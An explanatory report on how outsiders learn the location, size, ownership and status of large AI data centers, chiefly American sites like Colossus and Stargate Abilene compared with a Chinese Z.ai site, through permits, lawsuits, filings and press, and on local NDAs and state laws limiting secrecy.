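# How visible are American and Chinese AI data center sites, and what does the difference mean for targeting?

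## What does it mean for an AI data center to be visible?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers with chips specialised for artificial intelligence. Companies use these data centers to develop and train AI models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of the largest ones, treats neighbouring buildings as a single data center if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings as neighbouring if they are less than 10 kilometres apart. A site, in this sense, is the whole campus, which may be a single building.

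A frontier data center is among the largest or most capable of its time, and that standard rises quickly. Colossus 1, a converted appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, took the record for computing capacity in September 2024 with the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its capacity has nearly tripled since then, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), but it is still less than a fifth the size of nearby Colossus 2. Epoch AI finds that the industry record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

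### How large the largest sites are

AI data centers are large because of the way companies train models. A large training run spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips, which must keep passing results to one another, and that is easier when the chips are close together. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, so the buildings need cooling equipment. They also need backup generators and a grid connection large enough for a city. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, puts the total area of the three Colossus buildings at about 2.6 million square feet, or 24 hectares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would serve around a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that each gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, including the buildings.

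Researchers measure a site by its IT power or by the capacity of the whole facility. IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts, available to servers, network gear and storage, excluding cooling and other overhead. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that capacity. To estimate the capacity of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A "gigawatt data center" in a news story may therefore have a gigawatt of IT power, or it may have 700 to 830 MW, with cooling and other overhead making up the rest.

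Researchers can measure a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak performance. This lets them add up chips of different makes and generations. Epoch counts one H100 as roughly 2 quadrillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training.

The first group of chips at Colossus 2 shows how the two units work. The group belongs to SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI, and a stock-market filing gave figures of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes the 210 MW to cover only the servers. Adding 14% for the network and storage gives 239 MW of IT power. Each processor does the work of about two and a half H100s, so the group comes to 278,000 H100-equivalents.

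In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, in first place with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 came second with about 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. By the end of the month Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2, and the order at the top had changed:

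| Site | Place | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
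| Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta area, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, probably because Amazon fills its data centers with its own Trainium chips, while Abilene runs on recent Nvidia models. Estimates of a site's computing capacity based only on its power can therefore be far from correct.

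All five sites in the table are American. They are the five largest that Epoch AI has found, but there may be others as large that outsiders have not located. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%.

### Six things an outsider may know

Calling a site "visible" can mean that outsiders know it exists, where it is, who owns and uses it, how large it is, what work it does, or when it will be finished. Each of these facts rests on different evidence, and outsiders often know some but not others.

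People often know that a site exists before they know where it is. Epoch's researchers first read in the press that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, then learned the county, and finally found the buildings in satellite images. But while studying Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, they came across nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites that they had not known existed.

Ownership is harder to identify because one company may own the chips, another may operate the building, and a third, the user, may run its models there. In Abilene, the cloud company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses them. Of the 96 sites in one edition of its database, Epoch AI named a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and it marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. *AI data centers updates* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at a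 site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, from VNET, the Chinese data center company whose name the site bears, to "ByteDance (speculative)".

A data center may change users without any visible change outside. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed an agreement to use the whole capacity of Colossus 1. Satellite images from mid-June showed no major change to the site since February. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had not disclosed the agreement, someone viewing the images would have had no reason to think that a different company's models were now running there.

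Estimates of a site's size are uncertain. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW probably has between about 700 and 1,400 MW. Estimates of computing capacity are less certain because they depend on which chips are inside. On 6 November 2026, Epoch revised its view of the chips at a Huawei site in Wuhu, in eastern China, and cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

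A site's workload is usually the hardest thing to learn from outside. An operator can use the same halls to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run hundreds of small experiments, and can divide them among several users at once. A site's location also reveals little about who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many AI supercomputers can be used remotely through cloud services, so the country that hosts the chips may not be the country that uses them.

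Completion dates are forecasts, even for well-documented projects. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027. A year later it expected this to happen in the second quarter of 2028, at about 2,263 MW, which would make Fairwater the largest planned site it tracks. Projected sizes also change. In October 2026 Epoch lowered its projection for a site under construction in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

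### One American and one Chinese site

QTS Richmond 1 is a data center site in Sandston, Virginia, named after QTS, a company that builds data centers and leases them to others. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished a data center that uses only Chinese chips. The details below about the Virginia site come from Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 1* (2026). The details about the Chinese site come from two accounts of the Bloomberg report, TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*.

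| What an outsider may know | QTS Richmond 1 | Z.ai's data center |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Yes, from images, company statements and regulatory filings | On the word of one unnamed person |
| Where it is | Sandston, Virginia | Undisclosed |
| Who owns and uses it | Chip owner unknown, no user listed | Z.ai |
| How large it is | About 238 MW of IT power, 243,000 H100-equivalents | "1 GW", partly switched on |
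| What work it does | AI computing of an unknown kind | Training and development of Z.ai's models |
| When it will be finished | Fifth building running since November 2025 | Construction complete by July 2026, date of full operation unknown |

Epoch can track the Sandston site in Virginia building by building, from 47 MW in January 2024 to 238 MW less than two years later, but it cannot tell whose chips are inside. The best-known facts about the Z.ai site in China are the company and the purpose, but its location is unknown. The missing location is the more serious gap, because outsiders need it to check everything else. Anyone who doubts Epoch's figure for Sandston can buy a newer satellite image, which outsiders cannot do for the Z.ai site until they know where it is.

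The claimed gigawatt could also make Z.ai's site seem more powerful than it is, because Chinese chips deliver less computing per watt than Nvidia's current ones, according to Tom's Hardware. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) work out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. If Z.ai's site resembles Horinger, a full gigawatt of computing equipment there would provide about a third of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

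Some Chinese sites are publicised too, so the pair does not prove that American sites are open and Chinese ones secret. On 6 August 2026 Envision (2026), a Chinese energy technology company, issued a press release in English about its new campus in Ulanqab, which it has designed to grow beyond 2 GW. (Epoch counted 118 MW of IT power there when it first listed the campus as operational, on 1 November.) Other sites fall between open and secret. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays reports of another site in Ulanqab, of roughly one gigawatt, for the AI developer DeepSeek, with a possible partial opening in late 2027 or early 2028. These details come from people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the chip order.

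### Public visibility and what governments know

Everything above concerns public visibility, meaning what anyone can learn from documents, news and commercial imagery. Intelligence services also have their own satellites, intercept communications and recruit informants, and they do not publish what they find. American or Chinese intelligence analysts may know a site well even if no public database lists it, so a site's absence from Epoch's data is poor evidence that they have missed it.

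Journalists can learn of a site before some of the officials whose work concerns it, though. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* relays a Bloomberg investigation into Chinese companies' plans to install some 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, with a data center build-out under way in Xinjiang, in China's far west. Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who had taken part in, or knew about, American government inquiries into banned chips. None said they had previously known of the build-out, although an intelligence agency may have known.

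Visibility is partly a strategic question because policy writers have discussed attacking data centers, either to prevent a rival from pulling ahead in AI or to retaliate for an earlier attack. One thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that rival states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. An attacker would first have to know where the computing capacity is. For the United States and China, the questions are therefore whether one country's sites are easier to see than the other's, and whether the difference would matter to a government with its own means of finding them.

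## How do American AI data centers become public knowledge?

Most of what outsiders know about American AI data centers is public because of laws unrelated to AI. Cities and counties control what people build and where, states limit air pollution, and federal law requires publicly traded companies to describe their business to investors. A developer has to deal with many of these authorities before a large site can run, which leaves documents that anyone can read. Companies also publish a good deal voluntarily to attract investors and customers and to win their neighbours' goodwill.

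### From land purchase to operation

The records appear in a rough order, though several steps usually overlap:

| Record | Why it is public | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Land deed, zoning hearing | Counties register land sales, and residents may speak on changes of land use | That the site exists, where it is, sometimes who owns it |
| Building permit | Officials check construction against safety codes | Where it is, how many buildings, when they should be finished |
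| Air permit | Generators and turbines pollute, and residents may comment | Where it is, who owns it, how much power it may need |
| Water permit | Sites draw water and release wastewater or stormwater | Where it is, who is responsible for it |
| Tax agreement | A public body gives up revenue | Who is building, how much they will invest |
| Utility or grid filing | Utilities must plan for large new customers | That it exists, how much power it has requested |
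| Securities filing | Investors need to judge the business | Who owns and uses it, how large it is, sometimes what work it does |
| Lawsuit | Each side must give the court its evidence | Who owns it, how large it is, when equipment arrived |
| Local reporting | Residents care about noise, pollution and jobs | That it exists, where it is, what officials know |
| Executives' posts | Companies want publicity | Which chips it has, what work it does, when it started |

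The owner's name often becomes public only after the land purchase, because the deed may name only a subsidiary and local officials may have signed non-disclosure agreements. In July 2025, a company called MZX Tech bought land in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed a federal lawsuit over air pollution, and its *Complaint* (2026) traced MZX Tech to xAI, now called SpaceXAI. An email about a stormwater permit had identified xAI's vice president of operations as one of MZX Tech's responsible officers.

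Air permits are often the most informative local documents. Backup generators usually burn diesel, and some sites also run gas turbines as a main or backup supply. Both normally need permits because they pollute the air. An application for diesel generators lists how many there will be and the capacity of each. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate how much electricity a site will draw, since developers often buy enough backup power to carry the full load. Applications may also include the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found that air permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases leave out.

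Congress intended the public to take part in decisions about air permits. Under the part of the Clean Air Act that applies in Southaven, a company needs a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The company must state its expected emissions, and Mississippi's rules give residents the right to read about the application and comment on it. A developer would struggle to give residents enough information to judge the pollution without revealing how much generating equipment it planned to install.

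Permits are less reliable as a guide to what a company has built. Plans change after approval, and some local governments put no permits online. At the largest sites, backup capacity is increasingly well below the full load, so an estimate of that load based on generators alone may be too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and proposes satellite images as an independent check.

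Tax agreements and power requests become public because other people bear some of the cost. A county that lets a developer pay less tax has to justify the decision to its voters, and Epoch has used one such agreement to study Goodnight, a site that belongs to the developer Crusoe. A utility may have to build new lines or buy more power for a data center, which can affect its other customers. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, reported new requests for power in 2024, many of them from large data centers. In Memphis, the city utility's public updates have mentioned the power requests for Colossus 2. The utility said it had to serve any customer in its territory, according to the Tri-State Defender.

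### Colossus in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, has publicised much about the computers at its Colossus sites but disclosed little about the power plant that runs them. It boasted on its website that construction was "outpacing every estimate", and Musk posted the numbers and types of chips on X, his social network. Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s by February 2025, and xAI added 30,000 newer chips that July, for a total of 230,000. When Anthropic agreed to use the whole site in May 2026, it reported more than 220,000 chips and over 300 MW. Anthropic may have taken its numbers from SpaceX, but a customer who pays for all the chips has a reason to check how many there are.

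Outsiders learned about the gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site mostly from sources other than the company. The site started operating in June 2024. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported, citing the county health department, that the turbines were running without an air permit. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, found that xAI had operated as many as 35 turbines and had applied for permits six months after it started running them. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, released thermal images that showed more than 30 turbines running, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

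The county opened a public comment period that same month. Shortly after it closed, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association, announced that the project had reached "full operational capacity" and that xAI would remove some of the temporary turbines, the Memphis Flyer reported. On 2 July the county approved 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that the decision ignored turbines outside the permit. The permit alone would have revealed fewer than half of the turbines xAI had installed. Two weeks later the law center appealed on behalf of the NAACP (2025) and another group. Epoch now uses satellite images from a permit appeal by the law center as a source on Colossus 1.

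xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in another state. The Chamber had said, accurately, in May 2025 that there would be no turbines in Memphis for the new site. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, xAI acquired a former power plant across the border in Southaven, and Mississippi let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. A researcher who searched only Tennessee's permits would have missed the site's power plant.

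The lawsuit later supplied much of the missing information. A consultant for xAI had been emailing updates to the Mississippi environmental regulator, and the NAACP attached the emails to its complaint. In August 2025 xAI planned to install 16 turbines. By 10 September the plan had grown to 18 turbines with a combined output of about 400 MW, and in December the consultant told the regulator that nine more were coming. The NAACP calculated that the 27 turbines could generate at least 495 MW. It also submitted aerial, thermal and satellite photographs, which matched the counts in the emails.

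The complaint presents one side's case, so its claims about health and legality call for caution. Its turbine counts are stronger evidence because they come from xAI's consultant and match the photographs. But they are a poor measure of computing capacity, because a site may also draw power from the grid and may not run all its turbines at once.

Citizens have a reason to collect such evidence because the Clean Air Act lets them sue polluters. For some violations, they must first give 60 days' notice so that the government can act instead. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April, 60 days later. A court can impose penalties of up to $124,426 for each day of violation.

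The most precise figures for the computers came from SpaceX's preparations to sell shares. A company must file a registration statement before it offers shares to the American public, and investors can sue if the statement is misleading. SpaceX made its filing public on 20 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In an amended version, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company described Colossus 2 in three stages:

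| Stage at Colossus 2 | Processors | "Compute power" (MW) | Status in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 | Online |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 | Online |
| Next expansion | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 | Expected |

SpaceX added that Colossus 2 was training its next models, including Grok-5. That is unusually direct evidence of a site's workload, though it covers only the company's own use when it filed.

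Epoch based its June 2026 estimate for Colossus 2 on these numbers. The three stages add up to at least 830 MW of server power, which Epoch converted to 946 MW of IT power in the same way as for the first cluster. It kept that figure until November. The third stage was only a forecast in the filing, so Epoch checked it against satellite images. It estimated that the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and its electricity supply about 900 MW. Both estimates are slightly below 946 MW but close enough to suggest that most of the expansion was in place.

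Investors' lawyers also want companies to disclose risks, and SpaceX warned in the filing that court injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business, as The Decoder reported. But a company has some choice over what it publishes. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes an earlier draft in which SpaceX put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. SpaceX removed the number before publication and said only that its construction costs were considerably below the industry's benchmarks.

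### Stargate in Abilene, Texas

In Abilene, outsiders knew the site's location and approximate size before they knew for certain who would use it. Crusoe, which builds data centers for other companies, started construction in June 2024. Its first announcement described a 1.2 GW campus, Expansion Solutions Magazine reported. At that stage, the plan was for Oracle to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft, which would use it for OpenAI's work.

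In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centers. Asplund points out in *Unmentioned Stargate partner* that the announcement did not mention Crusoe, the company building the first of the data centers. Two months later Crusoe announced six more buildings in Abilene, for a total of eight, but would not tell Construction Owners whether they were for Stargate. The public therefore knew the number of buildings, their planned power and their construction schedule, but still had to infer the main customer.

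Crusoe's announcements also show how easily readers can misunderstand an exact number. The company first said that each building could run up to 100,000 graphics processors, or GPUs. By March 2025 it had changed this to "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). An NVL72 is a rack that holds 72 chips, so taken literally, the figure means 3.6 million chips per building. Epoch has found that companies who use this phrase usually mean 50,000 individual chips. Its own estimate for the first building, 127,000 H100-equivalents, is consistent with 50,000 chips that are each equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

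The power figures in Crusoe's March announcement probably use two different measures. The announcement gave more than 200 MW for the first two buildings, which is probably IT power, and 1.2 GW for all eight, which probably covers the whole facility. If both figures used the same measure, the first two buildings would be much smaller than the other six. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building at 103 MW of IT power, a figure that Crusoe had reported. Two buildings would then have 206 MW, and eight would have 824 MW before cooling and other overhead.

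To estimate the whole facility's power, Epoch compared six sources, some of them direct reports of the site's capacity and others its own calculations from the chips and cooling equipment. Its documents on Abilene include Crusoe's impact report for 2024, an air permit application for the first two buildings and a contractor's profile of the project. The six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building. Epoch settled on 147 MW, which it judged the most trustworthy figure and the most consistent with the others.

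The campus's eight buildings would need 1,112 MW at the lowest estimate and 1,520 MW at the highest, a difference greater than the power needs of many entire data centers. At 147 MW per building, the total is 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW Crusoe announced. The 147 MW estimate also fits Crusoe's figure of 103 MW of IT power per building, which comes to 144 MW with Epoch's usual 40% allowance for cooling and overhead. This agreement is less reassuring because at least two of the figures come from Crusoe. The estimates from chips and cooling equipment are valuable partly because people outside the company can repeat them.

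Outsiders have had more trouble dating the buildings than measuring them. Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that the two-building first phase was "live". Satellite images from that week showed that the first building was complete, but trucks and construction equipment were still around the second. Epoch dated the second building to 24 December, the completion date in a filing with the Texas building regulator for four data halls and an office.

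Sources still disagree about when the third and fourth buildings came online. Their building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating in Abilene, so only the first two buildings were running. Epoch allowed another month and estimated that the next two started on 23 May. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported that they were still not online in June, citing a recent press release from Crusoe. Crusoe's statement is probably the better evidence, since Epoch inferred its date from the appearance of the buildings and how long earlier ones had taken.

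In September, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, totaling 618 MW. That is exactly 103 MW per building, the figure Epoch was already using. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch lists them as operational from 1 November because earlier buildings took about seven months to reach full operation from a similar stage of construction.

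### Why companies announce their sites

Companies may describe their data centers to several audiences, and what they tell one audience can inform everyone else. To convince investors that it builds faster than its rivals, SpaceX said in its filing that it had brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days and the second in 64, compared with about two years for a typical new 100 MW data center. Crusoe needed partners to finance Abilene, and the law firm Husch Blackwell advertised its part in the resulting $15 billion joint venture, naming the investors, the number of buildings and the planned power. Lawyers and builders want new clients, so they may publicise a project even if its developer doesn't.

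Large sites also help attract customers. Amazon invited the New York Times to tour New Carlisle and promoted it as the world's largest data center. A finished campus is better evidence of a cloud company's capacity than a schedule. Recruitment is another plausible motive, because researchers who want to train large models have reason to prefer an employer with many chips. However, these documents offer little direct evidence of that motive.

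Developers also have to publicize their sites to win local consent. Crusoe has said the finished Abilene site will provide up to 32% of the city's property tax revenue and up to 25% of the county's, measured against the 2025 budgets. It expected nearly 5,000 people to work on the site each day during the expansion. In its 2025 impact report, Crusoe addressed worries about water by estimating that a 200 MW facility of its design would use about 910,000 gallons a year, less than ten American households use. These claims are meant to reassure residents, but they also reveal the scale and design of the buildings to outsiders. Epoch got Crusoe's power and chip figures for Abilene in a similar way, from a report that *Powering progress* (Chan, 2025) presented as an account of the company's work on climate and energy.

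Publicity of this kind tends to make sites look larger or more complete than they are. When xAI announced a third building, in Southaven, Musk wrote that it would bring the company's training capacity to about 2 GW, according to Converge Digest. Several months later, SpaceX told investors that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided about 1 GW. Musk's figure included a building that xAI had yet to convert from a warehouse, so a reader who took it as current capacity would have doubled the true figure. Announcements are therefore better evidence that a site exists, and of who is behind it, than of what is running there on a given day.

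A company may also lose control of when its plans become public. News of xAI's purchase of the Southaven warehouse came out in a report by The Information, which SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed on 30 December. The project qualified for state tax exemptions and special fee agreements with local authorities, so its investment and expected benefits were bound to become local political issues.

### Have changes to permitting altered what is public?

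In the Southaven dispute, one group of turbines went through the permit process and another did not. xAI applied for a permit to operate 41 turbines there. More than 200 residents came to a meeting on 17 February 2026 to oppose the project, and none of the speakers supported it, according to a letter from the NAACP (2026). The NAACP complained that it had received only three business days' notice of the next meeting, but residents could still learn about the plan and object to it before the regulator issued the permit on 10 March. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced an appeal a month later.

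The public learned much less about the turbines that xAI was running without a permit. Mississippi had exempted them as temporary and mobile because they sat on flatbed trailers. The NAACP had been following the plant closely and had sued its owner. In spring 2026 it learned that the number of turbines had grown to 33 and asked the court to stop them. The state regulator then told journalists that there were actually 46, Our Tupelo reported.

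According to DeSoto County News, the regulator held that federal requirements did not apply to sources that would run at a location for less than a year. Lawyers for the NAACP argue that federal law contains no such exemption. The Environmental Protection Agency has since ruled that turbines of this kind need permits before they can operate, according to Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP in the lawsuit. Drone footage showed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after that ruling.

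If regulators enforce the ruling, more information about on-site power plants should become public before the plants start running. Outsiders would get the same kind of information they eventually got about the Southaven plant, its size and ownership, but they would get it earlier and depend less on lawsuits and photographs. Where a state exempts temporary equipment, however, a developer can run a large power plant for months before its details appear in a public application.

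Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Lordstown, Ohio, which has one of the Stargate sites, had banned future data centers, and that residents had opposed another Stargate site in Michigan. Such opposition may add to the public record, since hearings, appeals and lawsuits have produced some of the most detailed evidence about Colossus. But it also gives developers a reason to delay naming a town until they have secured the land and the support of local officials.

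## What do American developers keep out of public view?

American developers often keep a project secret while they compare sites and negotiate with local officials. Most of this secrecy ends before the site starts running, but outsiders may never learn whose AI models run there or on which chips.

### How developers hide a project

Developers have several ways to keep their plans quiet, and they often combine them:

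| Method | How it works | When it usually gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Officials promise not to reveal what a company tells them | When the project needs a public hearing or vote, though some details stay secret longer |
| Shell company | A little-known company signs documents in place of the real developer | When a permit, lawsuit or announcement names the developer |
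| Code name | Officials use an invented name in public documents | When the developer announces the project |
| Redaction | Officials black out trade secrets and other business information before they release records | Sometimes never |

A developer usually starts by approaching a town's economic development office while still considering other places, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). Officials may agree to secrecy with little thought. When the development firm Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask for a nondisclosure agreement, the city said yes five minutes later, the Minnesota Star Tribune reported. Annie Harala, a county commissioner elsewhere in Minnesota, signed one without knowing that Google was behind the project. In FOX 9's *'It was really a breach of trust'*, she said she regretted signing.

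An NDA can cover almost anything a company tells officials. Students at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia used the state's freedom of information law to obtain agreements from nearby cities and counties. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports that Amazon's version covers any nonpublic information about the company that officials should reasonably consider confidential. Other agreements often hid the size of a project and its need for power and water. The students' requests did not always reveal the companies involved. Caroline County blacked out a company's name before releasing one NDA, and Culpeper County had signed one with an entity identified only as "The Company".

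A code name may hide the company but leave much of the project public. Early planning documents in Hermantown, Minnesota, described "Project Loon" as a campus of more than 200 acres with 1.8 million square feet of data center space. According to Route Fifty (2025), the project reached the permitting stage with its power demand, water use and future user still secret. The company later turned out to be Google.

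A project can stay secret for years. Officials in Pine Island, Minnesota, began discussing a data center, also for Google, in late 2023. A resident quoted in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities* complained that townspeople learned of it only in September 2025, four months before the city approved it.

In Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, at least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs about a data center. WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026) reported that some residents thought they had learned of it too late to stop construction. But by August 2026 the town, the developer (Applied Digital) and the cost ($3.6 billion) were public, and the site was not due to start running until mid-2027 at the earliest. Although the secrecy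 put residents at a disadvantage, anyone tracking AI infrastructure from a distance still had most of a year's notice before the site was due to start running.

### How common are these agreements?

The best-known count comes from the same Virginia university. Its researchers found that 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed NDAs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. (WLRN gives the same numbers but counts projects instead of localities, which seems less likely because the researchers requested records from cities and counties.)

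Reporters have found similar agreements in other states. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) covered more than 30 proposals in 14 states, and in most of them local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. The Minnesota Star Tribune found NDAs with eight cities, two counties, at least one state agency and one school district. In Michigan, the Detroit News sent records requests to 16 communities that technology companies had contacted, and four confirmed that they had signed NDAs, according to Michigan News Source.

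The investigations found NDAs in so many places that they are clearly an ordinary part of siting data centers in the United States, but the counts do not give a national rate. Journalists tend to look at contested projects, which may be more secretive than average, and some local governments do not answer records requests. Louisiana's count of at least 54 NDAs since early 2024 also covers other kinds of projects.

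Officials can also keep a project quiet without signing an NDA. Wisconsin Watch looked at seven large data center projects, worth more than $57 billion in total, and found NDAs in four. It found secrecy in the other three too. In DeForest, for example, officials worked on a $12 billion proposal for months before they told the public, and a ban on NDAs would not have required them to disclose it sooner.

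### Arguments for and against secrecy

Land prices are probably the best reason for early secrecy. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce, a business association, argued in FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* that owners raise their prices once they know which company wants their land. The risk is especially high for a developer who needs to combine several plots, since the last few owners could hold up the whole project. But this reason no longer applies once the developer has secured the land, so it does not explain why Hermantown's residents still did not know at the permitting stage how much water and power the project would use.

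Companies also want to protect trade secrets and keep their plans from rivals. Developers have also cited insider-trading rules, presumably because an official who knew about an unannounced project could use the information to buy shares. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, told reporters that without NDAs, companies would not share their plans with her agency and the state would struggle to compete for their business. But an NDA does not guarantee that officials learn much, as Harala's experience shows.

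Residents object mainly to hearing about projects late, when officials may already have negotiated tax breaks and be committed to a project's success. Experts told WLRN that secrecy also helps developers as they look for the best deal among counties, since each county knows less than the company about what the others have offered. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), which campaigns against corporate concentration, argues that companies use NDAs to prevent the public from influencing deals that taxpayers will subsidise.

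Contracts in which developers promise benefits to a community can be hard to find, even after they are signed. The Federation of American Scientists searched for signed examples and describes the difficulty in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*.

West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana attracted a data center without any NDAs. Its president, Kenny Havard, accepted that NDAs might be needed for proprietary information but said that land sales and tax incentives should be public. His approach would protect a company's designs and give residents most of the information they ask for, but it would offer less protection to a developer that is still buying land.

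### New limits on secrecy

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data center NDAs, but only Delaware's had passed a legislature by late August 2026 (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Delaware's House approved the bill 37 to 3 in June (LegiScan, *DE SB312*, 2026). The bill would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that hide information about data centers of 100 MW or more (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 312*, 2026). The five largest sites Epoch AI lists are all well above that threshold.

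On 29 October 2026, New Jersey's Senate passed a bill with stronger enforcement. Developers would have to attest that they had made no secrecy agreement as part of the land deal, and officials could not approve a project if its developer broke the rules. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026) reports that the bill also covers agreements with the people who sell the land. A ban limited to officials would still let a developer pay a landowner to stay silent.

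In Minnesota, a ban passed its first House committee without opposition but failed in the next. Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving* reports that nine Republicans rejected it after business groups testified. The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce's *Key issues* (2026) lists the defeat among the year's "wins".

Florida's legislature passed a data center law without settling the question of nondisclosure agreements, which the bill's sponsor told the Miami Herald he would return to in the next session. Florida's economic development agencies may keep certain information about a company's plans secret for 12 months. Companies could previously ask for another 12, but Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484 Revisions to Regulations of Large Scale Data Centers* explains that the new law ends this extension for data centers.

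In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned data center NDAs at the agencies he oversees, without going through the legislature. When reporters asked how the ban affected agreements signed by towns, his administration did not answer directly, according to the Sun-Gazette (2026). Those local agreements matter because a town or county usually decides how its land may be used.

California now requires a public environmental review for every new data center. Previously, some projects could avoid one if they already met local zoning rules. Amazon negotiated with Gilroy city staff for years and started building a $2 billion data center with little public input, according to KPBS's *New California law requires environmental analysis before data centers can be built* (2026). A public review may reveal more than a ban on NDAs would, because the developer has to publish information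 about the project, whereas a ban would only let officials talk about it.

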